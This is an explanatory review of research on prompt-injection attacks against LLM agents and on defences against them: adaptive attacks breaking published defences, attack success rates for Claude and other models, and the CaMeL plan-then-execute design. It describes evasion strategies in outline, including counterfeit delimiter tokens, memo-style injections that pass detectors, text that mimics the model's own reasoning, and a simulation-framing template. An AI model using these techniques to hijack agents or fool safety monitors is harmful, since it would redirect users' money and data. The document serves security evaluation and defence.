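In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences. The 14 researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and one, Chawin Sitawarin, had helped design StruQ, one of the defences tested. Ten of the twelve defend against prompt injection: spotlighting, sandwiching, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign, the four detectors, Data Sentinel and MELON. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, defend against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model. The team left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads any external data, because the attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen cases.

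Most of the papers that introduced these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but they measured those rates with fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated ones. Researchers who study image classifiers had learned a decade earlier that defences which pass such tests regularly fail against attacks designed for them.

All their attackers followed the same loop. They proposed some text, scored how well it worked, kept the best attempts and used them to write the next ones. The methods differed in who or what did the writing:

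- **Gradient methods** use the model's internal numbers to calculate which tokens to swap. The team found these unreliable and used them only on RPO.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model on its own successes and failures. This attacker also received the methods section of the paper that described the defence.
- **Automated search** has one model write variations and another score them from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries to the agent in each case.
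- **Human red-teamers** competed for $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, and they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded.

### What happened to the success rates

The search attack ran on 80 AgentDojo cases from the workspace, Slack and travel environments. In the table, the static test uses AgentDojo's standard attack template. The adaptive rates are the share of cases in which at least one of up to 800 queries worked. The first three columns of figures are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the last is for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

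| Defence | Utility without attack | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Adaptive attack success, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
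| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

The same search succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in 96% of cases. Reinforcement learning beat StruQ in every case, although the goal was only to make the model print a set phrase. Against Data Sentinel, it got the model to do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Attacks on the two jailbreak defences succeeded in 98% of cases for RPO and 100% for Circuit Breakers.

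The results for MELON show most clearly how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. On a Llama model, the attacker's search succeeded in 76% of cases without details of how MELON works and in 95% with them. With those details, the attacker wrote text whose effect depended on which of MELON's two runs the agent was in.

The headline contrast between near zero and over 90% does not hold for every model. Nasr and colleagues give a static rate "as low as 1%" for spotlighting and sandwiching, but on Gemini 2.5 Pro the rate was 28% with spotlighting and 21% with sandwiching, compared with 30% with no defence. Spotlighting therefore barely reduced the success of even the old attacks on that model.

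The adaptive rates also allow up to 800 attempts per case, which would raise any success rate, but successful attacks usually needed far fewer. The median success took 13 queries against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14 with spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard.

Many of the successful attacks presented the attacker's task as a step to complete before the user's task. Sandwiching doesn't stop this, because reminding the agent of the user's task gives it more reason to complete the supposed first step. Against the fine-tuned models, the attacker usually imitated the developer's instructions. The texts that got past the detectors often read like ordinary office procedure. This is the authority problem again, since nothing in the wording is hostile. A detector could catch these texts only by also flagging a lot of genuine office mail, and the low utility of Protect AI and PIGuard suggests that they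 already flag too much.

People did better than the automated search. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both groups attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But this compares the combined results of many people with a single run of a program. Only three people attempted all 29, and the search beat two of them. Participants also didn't know which defence they faced, or whether there was one, so their results reflect persistence more than inside knowledge.

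Outsiders can't check all of these results. *PISmith* (2026), which presents its own attack based on reinforcement learning, notes that the details and code of an earlier such attack, apparently the one used here, are not fully public. But *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the same general pattern, with attacks succeeding more often in adaptive tests than in static ones for every type of defence it examined.

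### The retest of StruQ and SecAlign

Five months before Nasr and colleagues published, *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) identified a simpler fault in the evidence for StruQ and SecAlign. The original tests relied mainly on a single injected instruction to print a fixed phrase, so a model might learn to resist that phrase and little else.

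The researchers downloaded the released StruQ and SecAlign models, both based on Llama 3 8B, and tried a wide range of injected tasks, such as correcting grammar or detecting spam. They scored attacks from 0 to 1, roughly the share of injected tasks the model carried out. A standard handwritten attack scored 0.03 against StruQ and 0.06 against SecAlign, compared with 0.52 against the undefended model. Both defences therefore worked quite well against an attacker who doesn't adapt.

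StruQ and SecAlign failed against optimised attacks. Jia and colleagues used GCG, the usual gradient method, and then adapted it to the defence. Because the filter removes the reserved markers, they searched the vocabulary for ordinary tokens that the model represents in nearly the same way and used those as counterfeit markers. On general language tasks, the adapted attack scored 1.00 against StruQ and 0.46 against SecAlign. On multiple-choice exam questions, it scored 1.00 and 0.88 respectively. These scores are approximate because the attacks take a lot of computing, so the team ran only 50 language-task cases and 25 exam-question cases.

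The defences also reduced performance more than their designers had reported. Accuracy on the language tasks fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and to 0.48 with SecAlign. The designers had used a model to compare each version's answers with those of an old reference model, and the defended and undefended versions had scored about equally well.

Jia and colleagues also tested the instruction hierarchy, on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Without any adaptation, the standard handwritten attack scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the two sets of tasks. These scores are high, but the injected tasks were harmless, and models seem to respond differently to harmless tasks than to harmful ones. When Chen and colleagues placed injections in tool results, which OpenAI's hierarchy ranks lowest, GPT-5 carried out 52.6% of them on a test of general text tasks. Its rate on AgentDojo's static attacks was 0.2%. GPT-5 may have learned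 to resist certain agent attacks without learning that tool results have no authority.

Two detectors also did worse than their summary scores suggested. PromptGuard raised a false alarm on 89% of clean language samples. Attention Tracker, which monitors a model's attention, perfectly ranked hostile text above clean text on the exam questions. But at its actual threshold it missed 69% of the attacks, and an adaptive attack got past it every time.

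### The defenders' replies

The designers of these defences have mostly accepted the results, and some had anticipated them. *StruQ* (2024) already reported that GCG succeeded 58% of the time against its Llama model, down from 97% without the defence, and called for more research on optimised attacks. The later *SecAlign* (2024) reported a 0% attack success rate in several further tests, including injections in Chinese and Spanish, but those tests used fixed attacks.

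Chen and colleagues, all four of whom helped to design SecAlign, now state that Meta-SecAlign "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks" and that prompt injection is not solved. They defend Meta-SecAlign as an improvement. In their own GCG test, which again used simple text tasks, the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time against the undefended 70-billion-parameter model, 53.8% with SecAlign and 47.1% with Meta-SecAlign. They also see detectors and limits on actions as complements to a trained model. That position is reasonable, but it fits poorly with the same paper's description of the model as "robust and powerful enough for secure agentic use".

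There may also be a technical answer. Nasr and colleagues point out that adversarial training made image classifiers somewhat more robust, but only when new attacks were optimised during training, and only against the kinds of attack used. StruQ and SecAlign instead trained models on simple, ready-made injections. Several of the same researchers have since proposed *SecPO* (2026), an adversarial training method aimed at stronger attacks.

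Other defenders have narrowed their claims. *RAISED* (2026), for example, claims robustness only against static attacks. Its designers also tried an adaptive attack, but the attacking model never got enough feedback to improve, so they did not count its failure as a success for the defence. Many earlier papers would have made more modest claims if they had applied the same standard.

### What a beatable defence is worth

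Narisetty and colleagues distinguish the claim that these defences offer no guarantee from the claim that they always fail. The retests support only the first. Most of the injections researchers have found on the open web are crude and reuse stock phrases, and a defence that stops only those still prevents some harm. Nasr and colleagues themselves call detectors a "useful—but limited" component.

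Their competition provides some evidence for this. On one workspace task, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, compared with 0.4% when MELON was running. That difference would matter to an attacker who can send only a few emails before somebody notices. But with PromptGuard in place, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A detector is unlikely to help attackers, so the rise probably reflects who took part and how hard they tried. The same factors may have affected the MELON figure.

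Combining detectors also helps less than it would if they missed attacks independently. Two independent detectors that each missed 10% of attacks would both miss only 1%. The detectors here learned from similar collections of known attacks, and an attack written as a bland office memo can get past all of them. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined.

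A layer of defence can even do harm. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave models emails that invited an automatic reply, when the user had asked only for a summary. An ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model replied about half the time, and the version with SecAlign's training replied in 85 to 88% of cases. The test was unfavourable to SecAlign because the developer's instructions allowed the agent to act on some requests in emails, while SecAlign's training assumes that it never should. On 4,300 handwritten attacks from an earlier public contest, neither model sent anything, but the SecAlign version warned the user about only 54.6% of the attacks, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary model.

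Li and Zhao cite a case in which a model trained to resist injections carried out account deletions in 78% of a set of attacks, whereas the version without that training had refused. They argue from such cases that model-level defences should be removed once software outside the model checks every action. That seems premature, because such software can't judge whether a summary is accurate or a hotel recommendation is sound, so the model's own resistance still matters for those outputs. A better response is to test each layer on the agent that will use it, for utility as well as security.

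Newer models may also be harder to attack than those in the 2025 tests. Even without an added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted all of AgentDojo's standard attacks, and the adaptive search took a median of 58 queries when it succeeded. Nasr and colleagues expected a larger budget to break it too, but didn't test this.

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, the best automated attack succeeded about 45% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and under 5% of the time against GPT-5. But with four separate runs, the attacker succeeded at least once in 30% of GPT-5's task pairs. Strings of odd tokens optimised on Qwen3-4B almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

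Attacks written as plausible prose transfer better between models. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a model write emails with forged approvals to fool Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the best of these emails, unchanged, also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63% of cases. Attackers have improved along with the models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), the most robust model tested resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but only 66% at the full budget.

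## Claude models from 2025 to 2026: how far training has reduced successful attacks

The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were all additions to existing models. A company that builds its own models can train them to resist injections from the start and improve that training with each release. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes unusually detailed results on this. These results are the best evidence that training might eventually be enough, but they vary widely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an attack success rate of 1.0% after 15 attempts on one test and 57% per attempt on another, and the two tests differed mainly in the attacker.

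### The Gray Swan competition

The first of those tests came from a public contest with $40,000 in prizes, run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model was vulnerable to some attacks, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

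There were 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that call tools, 15 for coding agents and eight for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls part of a marketing email in the inbox and must make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

In nearly all the scenarios, the attacker also had to keep the agent from revealing the attack in its final reply. Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a model graded the reply. The rule makes sense because users seldom read the full log of an agent's actions, but the headline rates therefore leave out attacks in which the agent took the harmful action and then mentioned it.

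Those attacks make a large difference to the best scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those cases also passed the check on the reply, which gives the 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only 24% passed the check on the reply, so its 0.5% implies a harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. If the reply discloses that the agent marked an email as read, the user can go back to the email, but disclosure is much less useful after a bank transfer.

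In other ways the contest favoured the attackers. They saw the conversation up to the attack and knew which tool call they had to trigger, and Gray Swan asked vendors to turn off any separate filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to single-turn attacks. That seems too strong, since a more skilled attacker could succeed more often under the same conditions, and later tests on newer models suggest that some attackers can.

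The success rate per attempt also doesn't measure how many scenarios had a weakness. Over about 12,000 attempts, participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. They succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly constant rate for every model, with no sign that participants were running out of them.

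The most encouraging evidence for training is that a model's resistance to attacks depended more on who built it than on how capable it was. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both score about 85% on a test of hard science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all the models, the correlation between capability and vulnerability was weak and could easily have been chance. The Claude and GPT models did clearly better than the rest, so something in how Anthropic and OpenAI train their models probably works. Meta's SecAlign model, which its designers trained specifically to resist injections, was not in that leading group.

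### Attacks that carried over to other models

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. Of these, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, compared with 53% on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba. Attacks transferred much better from strong models to weak ones than from weak to strong. The 44 attacks that had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had originally succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who defeats the most resistant model can therefore expect to reuse the attack on other models, although 44 attacks is a small sample.

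The rerun also included Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. It was vulnerable to 16% of the attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The set included attacks that participants had written against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which biases the comparison slightly against that model. But those made up at most 14% of the set, too few to explain the gap, so Gemini 3 Pro seems to resist these attacks better.

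No single strategy explains the successful attacks. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, and the most successful on average was writing text that looked like the model's own reasoning. It worked in 4.3% of attempts, compared with 3.2% across the whole contest. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models identify the source of text partly by its style.

Some attack templates worked across a surprisingly wide range of scenarios and models. One told the model it was inside a simulation, like the "holodeck" in *Star Trek*, and supplied a fake control panel. With only small changes, one participant used it successfully in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A company can train its next model to recognise this template, but the template's wide success suggests that models from different companies share weaknesses that no training set yet covers.

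### Gray Swan's benchmark and the Claude models

Developers now use attacks from Gray Swan's contests as a benchmark. Anthropic reports its results in system cards, which it publishes with each new model to describe its tests. The most relevant of its several model lines here are Sonnet, the larger Opus, and Fable, the most capable.

The series starts in November 2025 with Opus 4.5 on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Opus 4.5 did better than its competitors, some of which reached 92%, but an attacker who could make 100 attempts would still usually have succeeded.

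By July 2026 the rates on the newer benchmark were far lower. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5. In September Anthropic published results from a new round, in which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 6.5% of the time against Fable 5, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 1.0% against Fable 5.1. The drop from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is probably the clearest improvement in the series, because both models faced the same attacks.

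The score for Opus 5 more than doubled between July and September. The two scores are not directly comparable, because Gray Swan's September set had nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, and Anthropic had changed how it ran its models. Still, a rise that large shows how much a rate of a few percent depends on which attacks are in the set.

All the September scores also come from attacks written for other models, which are easier to resist than attacks by someone who knows the target. Contest participants tailor their attacks to the models in the contests, which makes those models look worse. To keep the comparison fair, Anthropic reports results only for models that were not in the contests, which is a sensible way to rank models.

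### Coding, desktop and browser agents

For two of its settings, Anthropic uses a tougher attacker called Shade, an automated system from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the new ones. For browser agents, Anthropic wrote attacks that worked on Opus 4.7 and reused them.

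The table gives the September 2026 results for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic has since released their successors, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Both tested models ran with "thinking" on, so they reasoned in text before acting. Each cell shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 with safeguards |
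|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older Shade | 200 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 0.39% (11 of 40) | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Coding, newer Shade | 200 | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Desktop, Shade | 200 | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
| Browser, reused attacks | 10 | 2.09% (7 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

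Desktop agents show the most impressive progress. VentureBeat reported that desktop attacks on Opus 4.6, from early 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. Within 200 attempts, the rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards, which match 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios. Shade beat Fable 5.1 in only two of 14 scenarios, with two successes in 2,800 attempts. Gray Swan may have changed the attacker or the scenarios between the tests, but such a large fall would be hard to explain without a real improvement in the models.

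Thinking accounts for part of the reduction. With thinking off, the rate of successful attacks on Opus 5 in desktop use rises from 0.18% to 3.57%. Anthropic's earlier system cards didn't show this effect because Gray Swan had mistakenly left thinking on in runs of the Claude 5 models that it labelled "without thinking".

Results for coding agents are less reassuring. No attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts per scenario. By September, the older version of the Shade attacker could beat Opus 5 at least once in 27 of 40 scenarios, though it succeeded in only 2.68% of attempts. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 91% of its attempts against the same model. The earlier low rate therefore reflected the older attacker's weakness more than Opus 5's resistance to attack.

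Anthropic considers the newer Shade unrealistically strong because it practises on the same scenarios used in the test, and real attackers rarely know their target that well or get 200 attempts unnoticed. This is a fair objection to treating 91% as a forecast, but an attacker can often reconstruct a coding agent's situation closely, since many agents work on public code with commercially available tools. Anthropic deserves credit for planning to make the newer attacker its main coding test, given how bad the results look.

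The Fable 5.1 results are also harder to interpret because Anthropic runs classifiers that watch for dangerous requests about hacking or biology, and an older model answers some of the requests they flag. Coding work often triggers the hacking classifier. In the newer Shade test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1, and all the successful attacks were among those. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and followed none of the injections.

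Fable 5.1 may therefore be far more resistant than its 57% suggests, but the classifier did not divide the requests at random. An injection that asks a coding agent to do something harmful probably looks more like hacking than an ordinary request does, so the older model may have received the more dangerous attacks. Either way, the customer is exposed to whichever model answers. Here, a safeguard against one kind of misuse seems to have made another kind of attack easier, although the switch made no measurable difference on Gray Swan's benchmark.

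Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it reports. Anthropic also warns, in the summary of the model's *System Card* (2026), that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Among the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often as a coding or desktop agent. Refusing a malicious user is a separate skill from ignoring instructions in untrusted text, so a model can improve at one while getting worse at the other.

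### The safeguards around the model

Anthropic supplements training with other defenses. Many of its products run what it calls probes, which inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. A second layer, auto mode, uses a classifier to block tool calls it classifies as dangerous. Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the table, "safeguards" means probes for coding and desktop agents, and auto mode for browser agents.

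Probes greatly reduced successful attacks in coding but made little difference on the desktop, where few attacks succeeded even without them. Even in coding, they help less against an attacker who keeps trying. Against the newer version of Shade, they cut the share of successful attempts on Opus 5 from 91% to 18%, but Shade still succeeded at least once within 200 attempts in each of the 40 scenarios.

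Anthropic argues that an attacker would have to defeat both layers of auto mode independently, since one checks inputs and the other checks outputs. Checking at two points probably helps more than combining detectors that read the same text, but Anthropic hasn't shown that the layers fail independently. The classifier that judges tool calls is a trained model, so it isn't a reference monitor in the strict sense. The injection results also don't include how often auto mode blocks something the user wanted, which Debenedetti and colleagues' utility measure would capture.

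### Comparisons with OpenAI and Google

VentureBeat compared disclosures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and found that only Anthropic gave separate attack success rates for each kind of agent and showed how they rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI published GPT-5.2's scores on injection tests it chose itself, without either breakdown. Google called Gemini 3 its "most secure model yet" and described improvements over earlier models, but gave no absolute rates by setting. Readers can't tell from these disclosures whether GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 was safer than Opus 4.6, or by how much.

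Gray Swan's benchmark is the closest there is to a common measure. In the September round, the best model from another developer was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without their probes, while the others ran through their normal public services, which may include extra protection. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 was also not tested on the desktop scenarios, which produced most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1. Because of these differences in testing, small gaps between models are weak evidence, but the gap between 1.0% and 24% is large.

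### What repetition does to a small rate

A success rate of 0.2% looks negligible. If attempts were independent, though, 15 of them would give an attacker a chance of

$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{15} \approx 3.0\%$$

Measured rates are usually lower than this formula predicts. In September, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.4% of the time with one attempt. The formula predicts 5.8% after 15 independent attempts, but the measured rate was 4.8%. The difference grows with the number of attempts. For Opus 4.5, the single-attempt rate was 4.7%, so the formula predicts over 99% after 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 63%.

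Some scenarios are more vulnerable than others, but the formula assumes they are all equally vulnerable. Suppose that attacks succeed 4% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average rate per attempt is still 0.4%. After 15 attempts, the attacker has a 46% chance of at least one success in the weak scenario and no chance in the others, for an average of 4.6%, which is close to Opus 5's result. Its desktop results look like an extreme version of this, since all five successful attempts were in the same scenario.

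An average rate therefore understates the risk to someone whose use of the agent resembles the weak scenario. When an agent has millions of users, an attacker can email the same text to many of them, and cares about how many agents obey more than about the chance of at least one success. The expected number is the success rate multiplied by the number of agents that read the text, whether or not the attempts are independent. At a rate of 0.1%, a million emails would hijack about a thousand agents.

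Even that calculation assumes that the attacker sends an average attack text. A sensible attacker would first try many versions on their own copy of the agent and send only one that worked. Successful attacks worked again at least half the time when Dziemian and colleagues reran them against the same Claude or GPT model in the same scenario. A stranger's mailbox would differ from the attacker's test setup, so the rate in practice would probably be lower, but it could still be far higher than 0.1%.

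Real attacks could also succeed less often than those in the benchmark, which are among the best that hundreds of motivated people could write. Most injections on the open web are crude. Failed attempts leave evidence, and a vendor that sees the same text in thousands of inboxes can block it. So the benchmark can't predict how many users will be hijacked in a year. It is better suited to comparing models, and recent Claude models are well ahead on it.

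### Whether anyone has solved injection in the browser

The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 "may have solved" prompt injection for browsers, citing Anthropic's July system card, in which no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. The same article noted that OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

In a later test, in September, Anthropic ran Opus 5 on 110 browser scenarios. Attacks succeeded in seven of them with the safeguards off and in none with auto mode on. Anthropic says customers never get the version without safeguards, because its Claude Cowork product always runs the probes. The absence of successful attacks therefore reflects Opus 5 together with its safeguards, which is a good result for the product but a weaker one for training.

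Finding zero failures in 110 scenarios also leaves some doubt. If the true failure rate were 2.7%, a sample of that size would still show none about one time in twenty. The attacks had worked on Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to auto mode.

Anthropic also warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", citing work by Nasr and colleagues. Its browser test is much closer to a fixed set than its coding test is. In coding, Opus 5's rate rose from under 3% to 91% once Gray Swan had a better attacker. That is a good reason to wait for an equally determined attempt on the browser before calling the problem solved.

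OpenAI's statement uses a different standard, because "fully" solved would mean that no wording ever works. The Claude results don't come close to showing that, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument about claims an agent can't check suggests that training can't achieve it for some tasks. A company might reasonably accept less for an agent that summarises news articles, but if an agent can move money, even a rare failure could be expensive, and the company can't tell in advance which wording will cause it.

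Although attack success rates are falling, Dziemian's paper, whose co-authors include staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, calls for defenses beyond training. It recommends designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from influencing which steps it takes.

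## CaMeL: planning from the user's request alone

If an agent finishes its plan before it opens a stranger's email, the email can't add a bank transfer to that plan. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, presents a system built on this idea called CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"). The paper's lead author, Edoardo Debenedetti, also led the work on AgentDojo. CaMeL combines two older designs, one that splits the agent into two models and one that fixes the plan in advance, and adds checks on the data that passes between steps.

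### Two models and a fixed plan

The split comes from Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A planning model, which Willison called privileged, takes the user's request and can call tools but never reads external data. A quarantined model reads external data but has no tools, and Willison assumed it might "go rogue at any moment".

Ordinary software, called the controller, connects the planning model and the quarantined model. If the user wants a summary of their latest email, the planning model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it under a name such as VAR1. The planning model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model, stores the answer as VAR2 and displays it to the user. The planning model sees only the names. Willison allowed an exception: it can see an answer that software has checked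 against a fixed set of categories, since an attacker can't fit new instructions into a category name.

He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and worse to use, and a single programming mistake that lets external text reach the planning model undoes the protection.

The fixed plan is one of six patterns that Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. In a plan-then-execute design, the model writes a list of tool calls from the user's request and then must follow it. If the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, the list is to read the calendar and then email him. An attacker who has planted text in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but can still rewrite the whole body of the email.

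That remaining weakness affects the two-model pattern too. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison credits the DeepMind paper with finding it in his design. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's address. The planning model has the quarantined model find the address. Anyone who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the agent then sends the document to a stranger even though it took exactly the steps the user wanted.

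### The invoice as a program

CaMeL's planning model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. It sees the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and nothing else. For the plumber's invoice, the program might look like this:

```
email   = find_email(sender="plumber", since="Monday")
amount  = ask_quarantined("What sum is due?", email, type=Money)
account = ask_quarantined("Which account should be paid?", email, type=AccountNumber)
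transfer(to=account, amount=amount)
```

The quarantined model supplies the values in the second and third lines. It must return them in the format the program specifies, here a sum of money and an account number, so it can't output a paragraph of instructions.

A third component, the interpreter, is ordinary software that runs the program. It attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value to record where the value came from and who may read it. The amount and the account number both come from the email, so they inherit its tag as external data. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the call's arguments against a policy. The policy might always allow a mailbox search, but allow a transfer only if the account number came from the user or from the list of saved payees. If the policy doesn't allow a call, the interpreter stops and asks the user.

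The hidden paragraph in the plumber's email tells the agent to send €5,000 to another account first. The program contains one transfer and no steps that forward mail or delete files, and the email can't add steps to it. But the email can cause the quarantined model to return "€5,000" and the thief's account number, and the program would then make its one transfer to the thief. Only the policy prevents this, by blocking the transfer because the account number is tagged as coming from the email and matches no saved payee.

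A more careful program would look up the plumber's account in the saved payees and take only the amount from the email. The attacker could then make the user overpay the plumber but couldn't redirect the money. How much an attacker can do therefore depends on the program the planning model happens to write, as well as on the policy.

The tags for permitted readers protect against leaks. In Bob's case, a policy can stop the agent from sending the document to anyone who isn't a permitted reader, whatever address the quarantined model returns.

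Willison points out that the split also has a privacy benefit. Extracting an amount from an email is easier than writing a program, so a small model on the user's own computer could do it. The company that runs the planning model would then never see the user's mail.

### What CaMeL guarantees, and on what assumptions

CaMeL's basic guarantee is control-flow integrity, an old term for keeping a program on the paths its author allowed. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) define it for agents in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. The agent's tool calls must stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. External data may determine which of the plan's existing branches runs, but it can't create a new one. The guarantee holds even if the attacker completely controls the quarantined model, and it doesn't depend on detecting an attack.

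The policies also guarantee that no value reaches a tool call if its tags break the rules for that call. Without policies, CaMeL guarantees only control-flow integrity.

Both guarantees assume that the user's request is clean, which it may not be if the user has pasted in a stranger's text. They also assume that tool descriptions can be trusted and that the software tags each piece of data correctly when it arrives. Somebody also has to write sensible policies and keep them up to date. The DeepMind paper lists this work among CaMeL's limitations, and Willison says that any system in which ordinary users have to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous".

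The interpreter must also track every value correctly, and nobody has proved that it does. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) note that CaMeL's designers called formal proof a "crucial direction" for further work.

Finally, confining an agent to its plan protects it only if the plan is narrow. One AgentDojo banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on this task without policies, the planning model twice wrote a program that could carry out whichever tool call the file specified. An injected instruction then specified the call the attacker needed, which the agent could make without leaving its plan. Requests that leave the choice of action to the content are a problem for other defences too. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that attacks succeeded much more often on these requests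 than on ones that specified the action.

### Results on AgentDojo

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. Some of the extra tokens probably come from failed programs, since the planning model has to try again when its code produces an error.

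No attack within the paper's threat model succeeded, but Garby and colleagues describe two that succeeded outside it. In one, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a document said, and the attacker had changed the document. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's check counted the attacker's text in the quotation as a successful attack.

Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, and found that its policies caused a much larger drop in task completion. With GPT-5.2 and no attack, CaMeL completed 66.7% of runs with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. With another model, MiMo-v2.5, the figures were 70.8% and 37.5%. They cite another team's similar result on the Slack tasks, where CaMeL completed 7 of 21 with its policies on.

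The samples are small, and the 37.5% has a margin of error of about 27 points. Garby and colleagues also have a competing system to promote. But a strict rule about payments would likely cause such a drop, because several banking tasks take the payment details from a file. A real user could approve many of the payments that the policy blocks, so 37.5% probably understates how much work CaMeL could finish in practice, though the result suggests it would have to interrupt the user often.

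The competing system, Randori, lets the planning model mark certain external values as acceptable before the agent has read anything. It completed 75% of the banking runs with GPT-5.2 while enforcing its rules. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacked runs went wrong, both on a task where the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file. Marking a value in advance means the system doesn't have to ask the user about it later, but it also skips the check that would have blocked those two payments.

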